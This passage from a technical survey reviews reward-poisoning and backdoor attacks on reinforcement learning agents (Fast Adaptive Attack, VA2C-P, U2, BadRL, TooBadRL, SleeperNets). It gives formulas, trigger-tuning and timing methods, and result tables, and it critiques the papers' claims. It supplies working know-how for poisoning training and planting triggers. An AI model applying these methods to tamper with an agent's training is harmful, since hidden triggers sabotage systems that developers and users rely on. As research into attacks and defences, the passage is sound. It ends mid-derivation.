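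The safety guarantee applies only in the long run and puts no limit on how long the agent may behave badly first. It assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, in which a false reward in one state also changes the value estimates for other states.

### Setting a false reward function and waiting

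A non-adaptive attacker chooses a Q-table and works backwards to the false rewards that produce it, as in MPI-SWS's method for teaching an agent any policy. Here the attacker starts from the true optimal Q-values. In the target states, the attacker raises the values of wanted actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers those of unwanted actions by the same amount. At every step of training, the attacker adds the difference between the resulting false reward and the true one. Each reward depends on one Q-value and a second one discounted by γ, so it changes by at most (1 + γ) × Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ, which is within the limit. The agent faces a consistent task whose solution is the target policy, so ordinary Q-learning will eventually learn that policy.

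"Eventually" can be a long time, because the agent has to try the relevant actions in every state. On the chain, it soon learns to move right and almost never reaches the wall. With ε = 0.1, it steps left only 5% of the time. A recursion in Zhang and colleagues' appendix gives the expected time for such an agent to get one state further left than before: 20 steps for the first state, 400 for the second and 7,620 for the third. Reaching the wall once therefore takes about 8,040 steps, and each state added to the chain multiplies the wait by roughly 19.

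The general bound on the number of steps where the agent disagrees with the target policy is of order L⁵, where L is the time the agent may need to try every action in every state. For an agent that explores at random with probability ε, L can grow exponentially with the number of states. In simulations on the five-state chain with Δ = 0.2, the agent disagreed on an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps.

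### The Fast Adaptive Attack

Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack removes the wait by leading the agent to the states where the attacker wants to teach it something. Its basic tool is a correction that reverses the order of two Q-values in a single update. Suppose the agent has just taken a wanted action, and an honest update would give that action the value q. The attacker adds

δ = [ M − q + η ]₊ / α

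where M is the highest Q-value of any unwanted action in that state, η is a small margin, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The wanted action then comes out on top. If the agent has taken an unwanted action, the attacker subtracts just enough to push it below the best wanted one.

Suppose an agent at the wall has correct Q-values, 0.3851 for right and 0.2466 for left, and happens to move left. An honest update would leave the 0.2466 unchanged. With η = 0.01 and α = 0.9, the attacker adds (0.1385 + 0.01)/0.9 = 0.165 to the reward, which makes the agent prefer the wall. On the next bump the true reward would pull the value back down to 0.27, so the attacker has to keep adding to the reward. Zhang and colleagues' measure doesn't count these additions against the attacker.

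A correction works only in a state that the agent visits, so the attack adds a plan for moving the agent around:

1. Rank the target states by their distance from the start, the farthest first.
2. Use corrections along the way to teach the agent the shortest route to the farthest target state, and teach it the target action once it arrives.
3. Do the same for the next target state, but keep the target action in every state already taught.
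4. When the agent agrees with the whole target policy, correct any value that starts to slip.

On the chain, the attacker first makes moving left attractive, then teaches the agent to stay at the wall, and then works back towards the goal. The order matters because if the attacker began by teaching the agent to move right in the second state from the left, an agent that never explored could not get past that state to the wall.

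With k target states, |S| states, |A| actions and episodes of at most H steps, the expected number of disagreeing steps is at most

k|S||A|H / (1 − ε) + (|A| / (1 − ε)) (|A| / ε)ᵏ D

where D is the longest expected travel time between any two states by the best route, allowing for random exploration. The part with H covers episodes in which the agent still needs correcting somewhere along its route, and the part with D covers journeys to the target states. The number of target states appears as an exponent. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each extra target state multiplies the travel part by 20. In grid worlds the whole bound is polynomial in |S| only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|.

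The attacker also has to be allowed large corrections. Zhang and colleagues found by simulation that on the chain Δ has to be about 1, which is as much as the reward for reaching the goal and more than seven times Δ₃. The size of the correction also depends on the learning rate. All their experiments on Q-tables used α = 0.9, at which one update almost replaces the old value. At α = 0.01, the correction at the wall would be 14.85 instead of 0.165, or the attacker would have to spread it over many visits. Their results therefore understate how large a single correction would have to be against a slow learner.

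### Training an attacker

Since the attack is a control problem, a second reinforcement learning agent can learn to solve it. Zhang and colleagues trained this agent to choose δₜ using TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions. Counting disagreements gives the agent little to learn from, so they replaced the count with a running measure of how far the unwanted actions' Q-values exceeded those of the wanted ones.

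| Attack on the five-state chain | Reads the Q-table | Largest change allowed | Disagreeing steps in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed false reward function | No | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | Yes | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack improved by TD3 | Yes | 1 | 13 |

The top row used smaller changes, so it exaggerates the benefit of reading the Q-table. But the benefit is still large, because even the best non-adaptive attacks found with TD3 improved only slightly when allowed bigger changes. On chains of 3 to 12 states with Δ = 2, the number of disagreeing steps grew roughly exponentially with chain length for non-adaptive attacks and linearly for adaptive ones.

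At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks no longer did better than non-adaptive ones. An attacker with little influence over the reward gains nothing from watching the learner, at least on this chain. Both kinds of attack still worked at 0.1, which is below the Δ₃ of 0.132, so a Δ above that threshold is sufficient for an attack but not necessary.

TD3 needed the handmade Fast Adaptive Attack as a starting point. Without it, TD3 did not produce all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because it rarely reached some of the target states. When TD3 started from the handmade attack, it imposed one target policy on a learner in a 10-by-10 grid in about 500 steps, half as many as the handmade attack took alone.

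The approach also extends to neural networks, but the attacker then has much more to track. For a deep Q-network, this includes all the weights and the contents of the replay buffer. Zhang and colleagues attacked a deep Q-network that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart and was still training. They froze all but its last layer to keep the problem manageable. The learned attack ruined the network's performance much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did.

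According to MPI-SWS's tutorial, adaptive attacks may be easier to detect because the attacker's rewards for the same action vary over time. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), on controlling a wireless network, considers a much cruder adaptive attacker, who waits until the agent's estimated Q-value passes a threshold and then flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it. Later backdoor attacks also set rewards based on the agent's current value estimates, but only in triggered states.

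### Predicting the next update

Policy-gradient agents have no Q-table to read, and few attackers fully know the rules of the environment. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) considers an attacker who sees only the batches of experience that the agent collects and can alter a batch before the agent trains on it. Both the number of batches the attacker may alter and the size of the changes are limited.

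In the VA2C-P method, the attacker simulates each update before the agent makes it. The attacker copies the agent's policy and trains a separate value network on the true rewards, which the agent may no longer be receiving. The attacker then computes the policy that the clean batch would produce, searches for an altered batch that would produce a policy with the lowest possible reward, and compares the two policies. If they differ a lot, the agent is vulnerable at that moment.

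The attacker spends the budget on the most vulnerable updates. For example, with 30 alterations left and 100 batches to go, the attacker alters a batch if its difference ranks in the top 30% of those seen so far. Sun and colleagues formalise vulnerability as a stability radius, the smallest change to a batch that makes the next policy differ by more than a chosen amount in at least one state. They prove that a change within this radius can lower the next policy's return by only a limited amount.

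The experiments covered four policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, and five tasks ranging from balancing a pole to controlling simulated robots. In almost every case, an attacker who chose vulnerable moments reduced the agent's reward more than one who made the same kind of change at random moments. Random changes to the reward often had little effect and sometimes helped the agent. An attacker who couldn't read the agent's parameters could estimate the policy by training a copy on the same batches, but this worked less well and still required knowing which algorithm the agent used.

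Another of their experiments is directly relevant to triggers tuned with a cross-entropy loss. The attacker wanted the agent to always move right, and the rival method altered each state to make the current policy more likely to do so. That method had worked on deep Q-networks, but here it mostly failed, even with much larger changes. Sun and colleagues explain that a deep Q-network takes the top-ranked action, so changing which action ranks first is enough, whereas a policy that gives the target action a probability of 0.51 will still do something else 49% of the time. VA2C-P, which computed what the agent would learn from the altered data, succeeded with small changes.

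With this method, the attacker plans only one update ahead. Planning much further would require knowing the environment, because the poison affects what the agent collects in later batches. The change that does the most damage now may therefore end up helping the agent later. The search also requires many repeated updates. For algorithms such as PPO, the attacker estimates the effect of each reward by changing it slightly and repeating the update. With batches of 80 steps, as in some of the experiments, each round of the search takes 81 trial updates. That was feasible for the networks tested, which had two layers of 64 units, but would take a great deal of computation for large models.

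### Unknown learners in unknown environments

Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker with even less information. In their attack, U2, the attacker starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. The attack assumes that a succession of agents train on the same task, as virtual assistants or self-driving cars might, and that each is a no-regret learner, meaning its share of clearly inferior actions shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

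U2 uses the early agents only to explore the environment. The attacker replaces each of their rewards with 0 or 1, chosen at random with equal probability. All actions are then equally good, but a learner that reliably finds good policies must try every action in every state many times to detect this. The attacker records how the environment responds and rules out environments that don't fit the data.

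The later agents receive true rewards whenever they follow the target policy and a fixed penalty whenever they do not. If the attacker knew the environment, the smallest sufficient penalty would be

[ Q(s, a) − V(s) + margin ]₊

where both values assume that the agent follows the target policy afterwards. Without that knowledge, the attacker chooses a penalty large enough for every environment that still fits the data. The attacker pays only when an agent deviates, so the average cost per step falls towards zero as training gets longer and the number of agents grows.

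An attacker who leaves the target actions' rewards alone may have to change other rewards much more. Suppose episodes on Zhang and colleagues' chain could start in any state. Walking into the wall forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, and moving right is worth 0.3851, so the attacker would have to cut the reward for moving right at the wall by more than 1.385. That is about ten times Δ₃, the level at which an attacker who also falsifies the target actions' rewards is sure to succeed.

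U2 does not read Q-values, and its penalties are fixed after the exploration phase. It avoids the exponential wait because it assumes that learners explore efficiently, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agent explored by occasionally acting at random. The advantage of adaptive attacks thus depends partly on how badly the victim explores. However, U2's assumptions are demanding. With 100 states and four actions, each agent's chance of failing to find a near-optimal policy must be below 1 in 3,200. Every policy must also have some chance of reaching every state, which rules out the original chain.

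An attacker who can change actions but not rewards can use the same weakness. MPI-SWS's tutorial describes an attack that leaves the target action unchanged and secretly replaces every other action with the worst one available. The agent therefore learns to value the target policy most highly, and the attacker has to intervene less often as the agent learns.

Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, object that U2's switch from exploring to attacking is hard to time. Rakhsha and colleagues do give a rule for this, which is to stop exploring once the data guarantee a penalty within a set distance of the ideal one. Li and colleagues' attacker has no separate phases. It keeps adjusting the false rewards as the agent gains experience, and sometimes replaces the true next state with another that the agent could have reached.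 This requires knowing which states are reachable, and Li and colleagues tested the method only in a maze.

In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made deep reinforcement learning agents learn poor policies by falsifying rewards in a small fraction of training steps. The attack worked on widely used algorithms, including DQN, PPO and SAC, even though the attacker didn't know which algorithm the agent used or the environment's dynamics. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) similarly made agents learn policies that the attacker chose.

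### Predicting which attacks can succeed

Zhang and colleagues' thresholds apply to agents that store each value separately. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies environments in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear functions of a list of features describing the state and action. Actions with similar features then have similar values, so the attacker cannot always raise one action's value without affecting others. For example, if the target action's features are the average of two alternatives' features, its value is the average of their values, so no linear change to the rewards can make it better than both.

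Their test solves an optimisation problem to find the largest margin by which false rewards could make the target action beat every alternative in the states the target policy visits, while that policy's own reward stays the same. If the margin is positive, the attacker can impose the target policy with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training. If not, some standard learners will resist unless the attacker keeps tampering at a steady rate. They also describe an attack for an unknown environment. This attack works on a single learner, whereas U2 needs a succession of them, but it assumes the learner uses an algorithm from a particular family.

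To check the test's predictions on three simulated control tasks, the researchers first trained a network to describe each task by linear features. One target policy made a running robot run backwards. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the agent adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted failure, the agent did not adopt that policy in 88% to 93% of cases. These figures apply to the learned descriptions rather than the tasks themselves. Different training runs produced different descriptions of the same task, some vulnerable and some resistant, so a developer cannot conclude from one resistant description that the task is safe.

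Reward poisoning can also mislead agents whose parameters are frozen. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, studied a transformer that uses a record of its recent actions and rewards to work out what to do in a new task. False rewards in that record can mislead it. They trained the transformer against a population of attackers that were learning at the same time. In simple tasks that involve choosing repeatedly among a few options, it then coped with a learned attacker significantly better than standard algorithms did, including some designed to tolerate corrupted rewards. It also held up against adaptive attackers, which chose each false reward based on the agent's earlier actions.

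## Choosing a trigger while the policy is changing

A backdoor's trigger has to work on the final policy, but the attacker usually has to choose it before training ends. Two published attacks account for this when tuning the trigger. BadRL looks for a pattern that the agent's ordinary training will reinforce. TooBadRL lets the agent train normally until it has almost finished learning, then tunes the trigger on the current policy. The two seem to contradict each other, because TooBadRL uses a kind of loss that BadRL rejects.

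### Poisoning the states that matter most

A wrong action costs an agent much more in some states than in others. In Breakout, Cui and colleagues chose "stay still" as the target action and poisoned only states where the best action was "move right". While the ball is far from the paddle, the agent can waste a step and still reach it. When the ball is close, one wasted step can lose it. They define the attack value of a state as

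V_A(s) = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, a⁺)

where Q\* gives the Q-values of the best possible policy in the untampered game. With invented numbers, moving right might be worth 10 in both states, while staying still is worth 9.8 with the ball far away and 2 with the ball close. The attack values are then 0.2 and 8, and the attacker saves the poison for the second state.

The attacker estimates Q\* beforehand by practising in a simulator. During the victim's training, the attacker keeps a list of the attack values of all eligible states so far, and adds the trigger to a new state if its attack value is in the top few per cent of the list and the poisoning rate is still below its cap. After training, the attacker again shows the trigger only in states with high attack values, whereas Kiourti and colleagues showed theirs in one state after another until the agent failed.

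These Q-values come from a finished policy, so the choice of states does not depend on what the learner has learned so far. That is reasonable here because the attacker wants to harm the skilled agent that training produces. However, early in training, the agent may rarely reach the states that matter most once it is skilled.

In the chosen states, BadRL forces actions and falsifies rewards as *TrojDRL*'s strong attacker does, but it sets the size of the false rewards to the smallest positive reward in the game.

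Cui and colleagues also prove that some policy meets the attacker's aims. They construct an altered game in which the target action and the best action swap roles in triggered states, so the best policy for that game takes the target action in those states and plays normally elsewhere. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally and that each targeted state has a single best action. It does not show that an agent would learn this policy from three poisoned steps in every 100,000, the rate in some of their experiments.

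### A trigger that ordinary training reinforces

At that rate, the agent trains on about 33,000 clean steps for each poisoned one, and the clean steps may erase what the poisoned one taught. BadRL tries to prevent this by choosing a trigger whose training gradient is related to the gradient from clean data. For each targeted state, the attacker computes g_clean, the gradient of the learning objective on the ordinary state, and g_poisoned, the gradient on the same state with the trigger added. The attacker then adjusts the trigger to maximise the mutual information between them. For two quantities X and Y that take separate values, this is

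MI(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero when X and Y are independent, and it grows as either one becomes easier to predict from the other.

The objective comes from *Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022). They planted a dormant backdoor in a network before release, and the user's own fine-tuning then activated it. They did this by maximising the mutual information between the gradients of ordinary and malicious data. Cui and colleagues use the same quantity to choose a trigger, hoping that an agent learning the game will also strengthen its response to the trigger.

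Mutual information is an odd measure for this purpose because it doesn't account for direction. Suppose the clean and backdoor gradients were each a single number, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their mutual information would be 1 bit whether they always had the same sign or always had opposite signs, but with opposite signs each clean update would undo the backdoor. Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching does account for direction.

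The two updates also partly conflict. In Breakout, the clean update makes "move right" more likely, and the poisoned update makes "stay still" more likely on almost the same image. These updates oppose each other in the network's last layer, which computes the action probabilities, so any mutual reinforcement would probably have to come from earlier layers. Cui and colleagues do not report the angle between the gradients or explain how they estimated mutual information between vectors with so many components, which is a hard statistical problem. The evidence that clean training helps the backdoor is therefore indirect and depends on how well the attack worked.

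Cui and colleagues reject the cross-entropy trigger loss because it assumes a static policy, and say that the mutual-information objective adapts as the policy changes. But their published algorithm takes as input a trigger that is fixed before the first training step. They also describe the triggers as specific to each state, although the algorithm adds the same pattern δ every time.

If the algorithm describes the method accurately, BadRL and its cross-entropy variant both fix the trigger pattern in advance. The variant's cross-entropy loss measures the network's current behaviour, while BadRL's mutual-information objective measures how training on the pattern would change that behaviour, as gradient matching did for image classifiers.

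### How much access the attacker needs

Cui and colleagues call BadRL a black-box attack because the attacker does not know the victim's learning algorithm or the rules of the environment. With unlimited practice in a simulator, the attacker can estimate attack values without that knowledge. But to compute gradients, the attacker needs a network's architecture and weights, as well as a learning objective, which depends on the algorithm.

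Cui and colleagues do not specify which network supplies the gradients. The black-box label makes sense if the gradients come from a practice agent that the attacker has trained, and the algorithm already uses the attacker's own policy to decide which states to target. If the gradients come from the victim's own network, the attack is not black-box in the usual sense. The paper also does not test a trigger made on one type of network against a victim with another, a test that poisons for image classifiers often failed.

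The main version of BadRL also requires the attacker to override the agent's actions during training. A weaker version that changes only states and rewards still had a success rate of 88% on Breakout, compared with 100% for the main version, and cut the agent's return by 79% instead of 85%.

### The comparison on four Atari games

Cui and colleagues compared BadRL with *TrojDRL* and with BadRL-CE, the variant that tunes its trigger with the cross-entropy loss. They poisoned 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Q\*bert and Space Invaders, roughly a tenth of the rate at which *TrojDRL* originally succeeded. The results are averages over five training runs per game, with 30 test episodes each. The last column gives the share of test states in which the attacker showed the trigger.

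| Game | Attack | Attack success rate | Benign return against an unpoisoned agent | Return lost under attack | Test states triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | BadRL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.69% |
| Pong | BadRL-CE | 100% | 99.8% | 59.3% | 2.63% |
| Pong | TrojDRL | 99.4% | 98.7% | 87.8% | 12.47% |
| Breakout | BadRL | 100% | 100% | 84.9% | 0.47% |
| Breakout | BadRL-CE | 0.43% | 94.6% | 20.1% | 1.01% |
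| Breakout | TrojDRL | 26.8% | 94.9% | 3.1% | 1.04% |
| Q\*bert | BadRL | 100% | 93.9% | 75.9% | 0.99% |
| Q\*bert | BadRL-CE | 100% | 83.4% | 58.1% | 0.73% |
| Q\*bert | TrojDRL | 35.3% | 78.0% | 5.4% | 2.02% |
| Space Invaders | BadRL | 100% | 99.2% | 76.1% | 4.90% |
| Space Invaders | BadRL-CE | 89.7% | 79.3% | 49.7% | 3.02% |
| Space Invaders | TrojDRL | 15.9% | 95.5% | 32.6% | 8.62% |

On Breakout, the cross-entropy trigger's success rate fell during training, from 7% at the first test Cui and colleagues report to below 1% at the last. BadRL's success rate was 76% at the first test and 100% at every later one.

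That first test is labeled as coming after 10,000 training steps. These steps are probably updates. If they were time steps, the algorithm would have allowed at most one of them to be poisoned by then, so the trigger must have worked with almost no poisoning.

In the other three games, the cross-entropy trigger produced the target action in 90% to 100% of triggered states. It did less damage than BadRL's trigger, but the attacker also showed it less often. Dividing the return lost by the share of states triggered gives 21.3 for BadRL and 22.5 for BadRL-CE in Pong, 76.6 and 79.5 in Q\*bert, and 15.5 and 16.5 in Space Invaders. These figures don't suggest that the cross-entropy trigger did less harm each time it appeared, though damage may not be proportional to the number of triggers, since an agent can lose each life only once.

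It did reduce benign return more than BadRL, most clearly in Space Invaders, where the poisoned agent earned 79% of a clean agent's return, compared with 99% under BadRL. The gap in Q\*bert is less certain because BadRL-CE's standard deviation there was 9.7 percentage points. In Pong, there was almost no difference.

Pong is a weak test of triggers because even *TrojDRL*'s grey square worked there. On Q\*bert and Space Invaders, the cross-entropy trigger succeeded far more often than the grey square, although part of that gain may come from BadRL's choice of states. The evidence that cross-entropy tuning fails on a learning policy therefore comes mainly from one game.

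A separate experiment on Breakout kept BadRL's choice of states but used a handmade trigger, whose position and colour the researchers picked by a simple search. In the table, BadRL means the version with the tuned trigger.

| Share of training steps poisoned | Success, handmade trigger | Success, BadRL | Benign return, handmade trigger | Benign return, BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 4% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
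| 0.03% | 93% | 100% | 84% | 97% |
| 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 24% |

The handmade trigger thus needed about ten times as much poison as BadRL's, and at 0.3% both versions ruined the agent's normal play. Cui and colleagues did not test the cross-entropy trigger at the higher rates. Both it and the handmade trigger failed at 0.003%, but the handmade trigger worked with more poison.

These results support a narrower claim than Cui and colleagues make. On Breakout, the mutual-information trigger worked with much less poison than the alternatives. The experiments do not show that BadRL-CE failed because the policy was changing. Cui and colleagues also omitted the check on an unpoisoned agent that Kiourti and colleagues had required, so some of the attack's success could be due to evasion.

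### Waiting until performance levels off

*TooBadRL* optimises when to begin poisoning, which input to alter and what value to give it. It calls the delay before the attack a "freeze period", although the policy keeps learning throughout.

The attacker regularly measures the agent's average return and compares the latest group of scores with the group before it, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five scores in each group, which the paper gives as an example, the test works like this:

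1. Pair each recent score with the corresponding earlier one and calculate the difference.
2. Rank the five differences by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences. The maximum is 15.
4. Calculate how likely a sum at least this large would be if the agent were no longer improving. If the probability is above 0.05, start the attack.

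There are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of positive and negative differences. A sum of 15 has a probability of 1/32, or 0.031. A sum of 14 or more has a probability of 2/32, or 0.063, which is above the limit. The attacker therefore keeps waiting only if all five recent scores exceed their earlier counterparts.

The rule can easily start the attack too soon. If an agent is still improving and each recent score has an 80% chance of beating its counterpart, all five will do so only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The other 67% of the time, the attack would begin while the agent was still learning. It would also begin if scores were flat before the agent had learned anything. In practice, the rule did about as well as the best fixed delay in the four tasks where the researchers compared them.

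Poisoning from the start held back normal performance in all four tasks: the hopping robot, a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), a single pendulum and a two-legged walker. In most of them, normal performance and attack success both came close to their best values once poisoning was delayed by 40% to 50% of training. BadRL poisoned from the start without this harm on Breakout, but at a rate of only 0.003%. *TooBadRL* does not give its poisoning rate, and its attack shows the trigger more often whenever the success rate is below half its target. Early poisoning may therefore be harmful mainly when the poisoning rate is high.

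### Choosing the input and its value

Once the agent's performance has levelled off, the attacker looks for the input, such as one joint angle or velocity, that most affects the policy's output. *TooBadRL* measures this with Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when the input's true value replaces a typical one, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be filled in.

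Suppose a policy has two inputs, A and B. With typical values for both, it takes some action with probability 0.2. With the true value of A alone, the probability is 0.5, with B alone 0.3, and with both 0.8. Adding A raises the probability by 0.3 if A comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. B's Shapley value is 0.2, and the two add up to the total change of 0.6. The attacker estimates Shapley values over many states, averages their magnitudes for each input, and puts the trigger in the input with the largest average.

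The attacker then tunes that input's value, within the range the environment allows, to minimise the cross-entropy trigger loss at a single typical state, such as an average one. For continuous actions, the loss is instead the squared distance between the policy's average action and the target.

Poisoning starts after that. The attacker adds the trigger at intervals, sometimes forces the target action, and replaces the reward with a large positive one whenever the agent takes that action. Like BadRL, *TooBadRL* assumes more access than its stated threat model allows, because the tuning differentiates through the victim's policy network, whose structure the attacker is not supposed to know. With only one number to choose, the attacker could probably do without gradients by trying different values and reading the action probabilities, but that still requires access to the policy's outputs.

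*TooBadRL* combines normal performance, scaled from 0 to 1, and attack success rate into a balanced utility score:

score = 2 × performance × success / (performance + success)

The table compares ways of choosing the trigger's value for agents trained with PPO. All the columns use the same input and differ only in the value assigned to it.

| Task | Tuned | Median of observed values | Maximum observed value | Random value |
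|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.999 | 0.893 | 0.687 | 0.294 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.980 | 0.738 | 0.527 | 0.199 |
| Pendulum | 0.971 | 0.892 | 0.692 | 0.258 |
| Hopper | 0.983 | 0.703 | 0.410 | 0.162 |

Altering more inputs did not help overall. On the walker, changing all of them raised the success rate from 98.1% to 99.7% but lowered normal performance from 0.979 to 0.929. Adding random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction while tuning the value reduced the score to between 0.83 and 0.86, and noise of up to 0.10 brought it near or below 0.20 in several tasks.

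The poor results with random values are surprising. Any fixed value that rarely occurs naturally ought to give the agent something to associate with the reward, and Gong and colleagues planted backdoors using simple median values. One possible explanation is that *TooBadRL*'s trigger relies heavily on how the policy already responds to it. Neither *TooBadRL* nor *BadRL* tests the tuned trigger on an unpoisoned agent, which would show how much the poisoning added.

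### The reported figures and the effect of re-tuning

*TooBadRL* mislabels four combined scores for PPO as attack success rates in its introduction. According to its tables, the combined scores are 0.9994 on Acrobot, 0.9796 on the walker, 0.9711 on the pendulum and 0.9833 on the hopper. The corresponding success rates, in the same order, are 0.9989, 0.9807, 0.9439 and 0.9673, so the error is largest for the pendulum. In the main comparison, which averages ten training runs instead of five, the success rates are 0.9478, 0.9483, 0.8986 and 0.9826.

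With PPO, TooBadRL averaged a success rate of 94% and normal performance of 0.90 across the nine tasks in that comparison. BadRL averaged 80% and 0.94, and TrojDRL 77% and 0.81. These results do not show which way of tuning a trigger is better, because the attacks also differ in their timing, rewards and frequency. Averaged over three learning algorithms, TooBadRL's combined score was the highest in every task, but in three tasks it led the next-best attack by less than 0.005.

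The standard attack tunes the trigger once, after the delay. Tuning it 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 times during the rest of training changed the combined score by at most 0.002 in any of the four tasks. A trigger tuned on a policy that has levelled off therefore seems to keep working for the rest of training.

Such a small difference is hard to interpret because scores vary between runs. In another experiment, the researchers varied the Wilcoxon test's significance threshold between 0.05 and 0.10. With five scores in each group, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.06 give the same rule, because no possible p-value falls between them. Yet the hopper's score was 0.983 with one and 0.948 with the other. If the experiments used groups of five, that gap of 0.035 is variation between runs of the same attack. The re-tuned attacks agreed within 0.002 probably because they shared their random seeds and the same training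 up to the start of the attack.

Poisoning could also explain the agreement. Once the agent has learned to respond to one value, that value gives a low loss, and a new search is likely to settle on or near it. The trigger could therefore stay the same even if the rest of the policy was still changing.

### Whether waiting explains the difference

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Cui and colleagues object to cross-entropy tuning because it assumes that the policy has stopped changing. *TooBadRL* waits until that assumption is nearly true. Its trigger resembles (2, 0) in the toy example because choosing the most influential input means relying on weights that the ordinary task also uses. But once performance has levelled off, clean training is less likely to change those weights.

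A policy's weights can keep changing even when its return stays the same. Some training software deliberately keeps a network able to learn, for example by resetting some of its weights. *Angel or Demon*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calls such measures plasticity interventions and examines their effect on backdoors in 14,664 cases. Earlier attack studies mostly left them out, although modern agents commonly use them.

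Waiting also uses up part of the training run. In *TrojDRL*, the agent did not learn the backdoor on Breakout when the attacker did all the poisoning at the end of training. *TooBadRL*'s delays of 40% to 50% left at least half of training. A developer who stopped training soon after performance levelled off would leave this kind of attacker little time.

The amount of poison may also explain the difference. BadRL-CE failed at a poisoning rate of 0.003%, while *TooBadRL* poisons more often until its trigger begins to work. The trigger size, tasks and rewards also differed.

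*TooBadRL*'s results allow a rough check of whether policy changes weaken tuned triggers. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, whereas A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method, does not. If policy changes weaken tuned triggers, then switching the victim from PPO to A2C should hurt them more than it hurts fixed triggers. Averaged over the nine tasks, the success rate of *TooBadRL*'s tuned triggers fell from 94% with PPO to 63% with A2C, and that of *TrojDRL*'s fixed triggers fell from 77% to 45%. The drops are almost equal, so this comparison gives no sign that tuned triggers are more fragile. The evidence is weak, though, because the agents trained with A2C also played worse.

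A better experiment would keep the task, the learning algorithm and the number of poisoned steps the same. The researchers would train one clean agent, saving one copy early in training and another after its performance levelled off. For each copy, they would tune one trigger with the cross-entropy loss and another with mutual information, then continue training with poisoned data for the same number of updates. If the changing policy is the problem, the cross-entropy trigger should do much worse than the mutual-information trigger from the early copy, and about as well from the late one. If waiting helps only because the agent has already learned its task, early poisoning should damage normal performance with either trigger, and the gap between the triggers' success rates should be about the same for both copies.

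Repeating the experiment at 0.003% and 0.03% would show whether more poison closes the gap. To measure how often a trigger works without a backdoor, the researchers would also need to continue training each copy without poison and then show it the triggers.

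## Rewards recalculated from the agent's current values

BadRL and TooBadRL fit the trigger or the timing to the learner, but both give a fixed false reward for the target action. An agent learns from returns rather than single rewards, so if the target action leads to a bad state, later losses can outweigh the false reward. The size of those losses depends on how well the current policy performs. SleeperNets, the 2024 attack by Rathbun and colleagues, replaces this static reward poisoning with dynamic reward poisoning, in which the attacker computes each false reward from an estimate of the current policy's value.

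### Two tasks that defeat a fixed reward

In static poisoning, the attacker sets the reward in a triggered state to +c for the target action and −c for any other action. Rathbun and colleagues prove that for every c and every poisoning rate, there is a task in which this attack fails.

In one such task, the target action brings no reward after the bonus, while the alternative leads to a state called Survive, where the agent collects c at every later step. If the trigger appears at the start, the returns are

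target action: c

alternative: −c + γc + γ²c + … = −c + γc/(1 − γ)

The alternative is better whenever γ is above 2/3. The paper gives a threshold of 1/2 because its sum starts one step too early, but this error doesn't affect the conclusion. At γ = 0.99, the alternative is worth 98c and the target action is worth only c.

The proof picks the task after the attacker has picked c, so it does not show that any single task defeats every c. As an illustration, suppose that Survive pays 1 per step whatever c is, that γ = 0.99, and that the trigger appears in 0.5% of states. The target action then wins if

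2c > 99 × (0.995 + 0.005c)

which requires a c of about 65 or more. An attacker could simply pay that much, were it not for the other counterexample.

There, the agent can reach a finish by a fast route or by a slow one that passes through an extra state. The extra state is one more chance to meet the trigger and collect c. If the finish pays F and the poisoning rate is β, the detour earns βc on average and costs (1 − γ)F in delay, so the agent learns to dawdle whenever

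βc > (1 − γ)F

In Rathbun and colleagues' version, F equals c, and the slow route gives the higher return if γ is above 1 − β. With F = 1 and the numbers used above, it gives the higher return when c is above 2. In a task with both features, c would have to be above 65 for the backdoor and below 2 for normal behaviour, so no fixed reward would work.

### Subtracting the future

SleeperNets' reward function removes both problems. Let V′ be the value of the current policy in the tampered task, x an ordinary state, δ(x) the same state with the trigger added, and s′ whatever state comes next. The false reward r′ depends on where the step begins and ends:

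from an ordinary state to an ordinary state: r′ = r

from an ordinary state to a triggered state δ(x): r′ = r − γV′(δ(x)) + γV′(x)

from a triggered state to any state: r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV′(s′)

The term 1[a = a⁺] is 1 if the agent takes the target action and 0 if it does not.

An agent that acts in a triggered state receives r′ and then continues from s′, which is worth γV′(s′) to it now. The two add up to

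1[a = a⁺] − γV′(s′) + γV′(s′) = 1[a = a⁺]

so the future drops out. Averaging over the actions that the policy might take gives the paper's first lemma:

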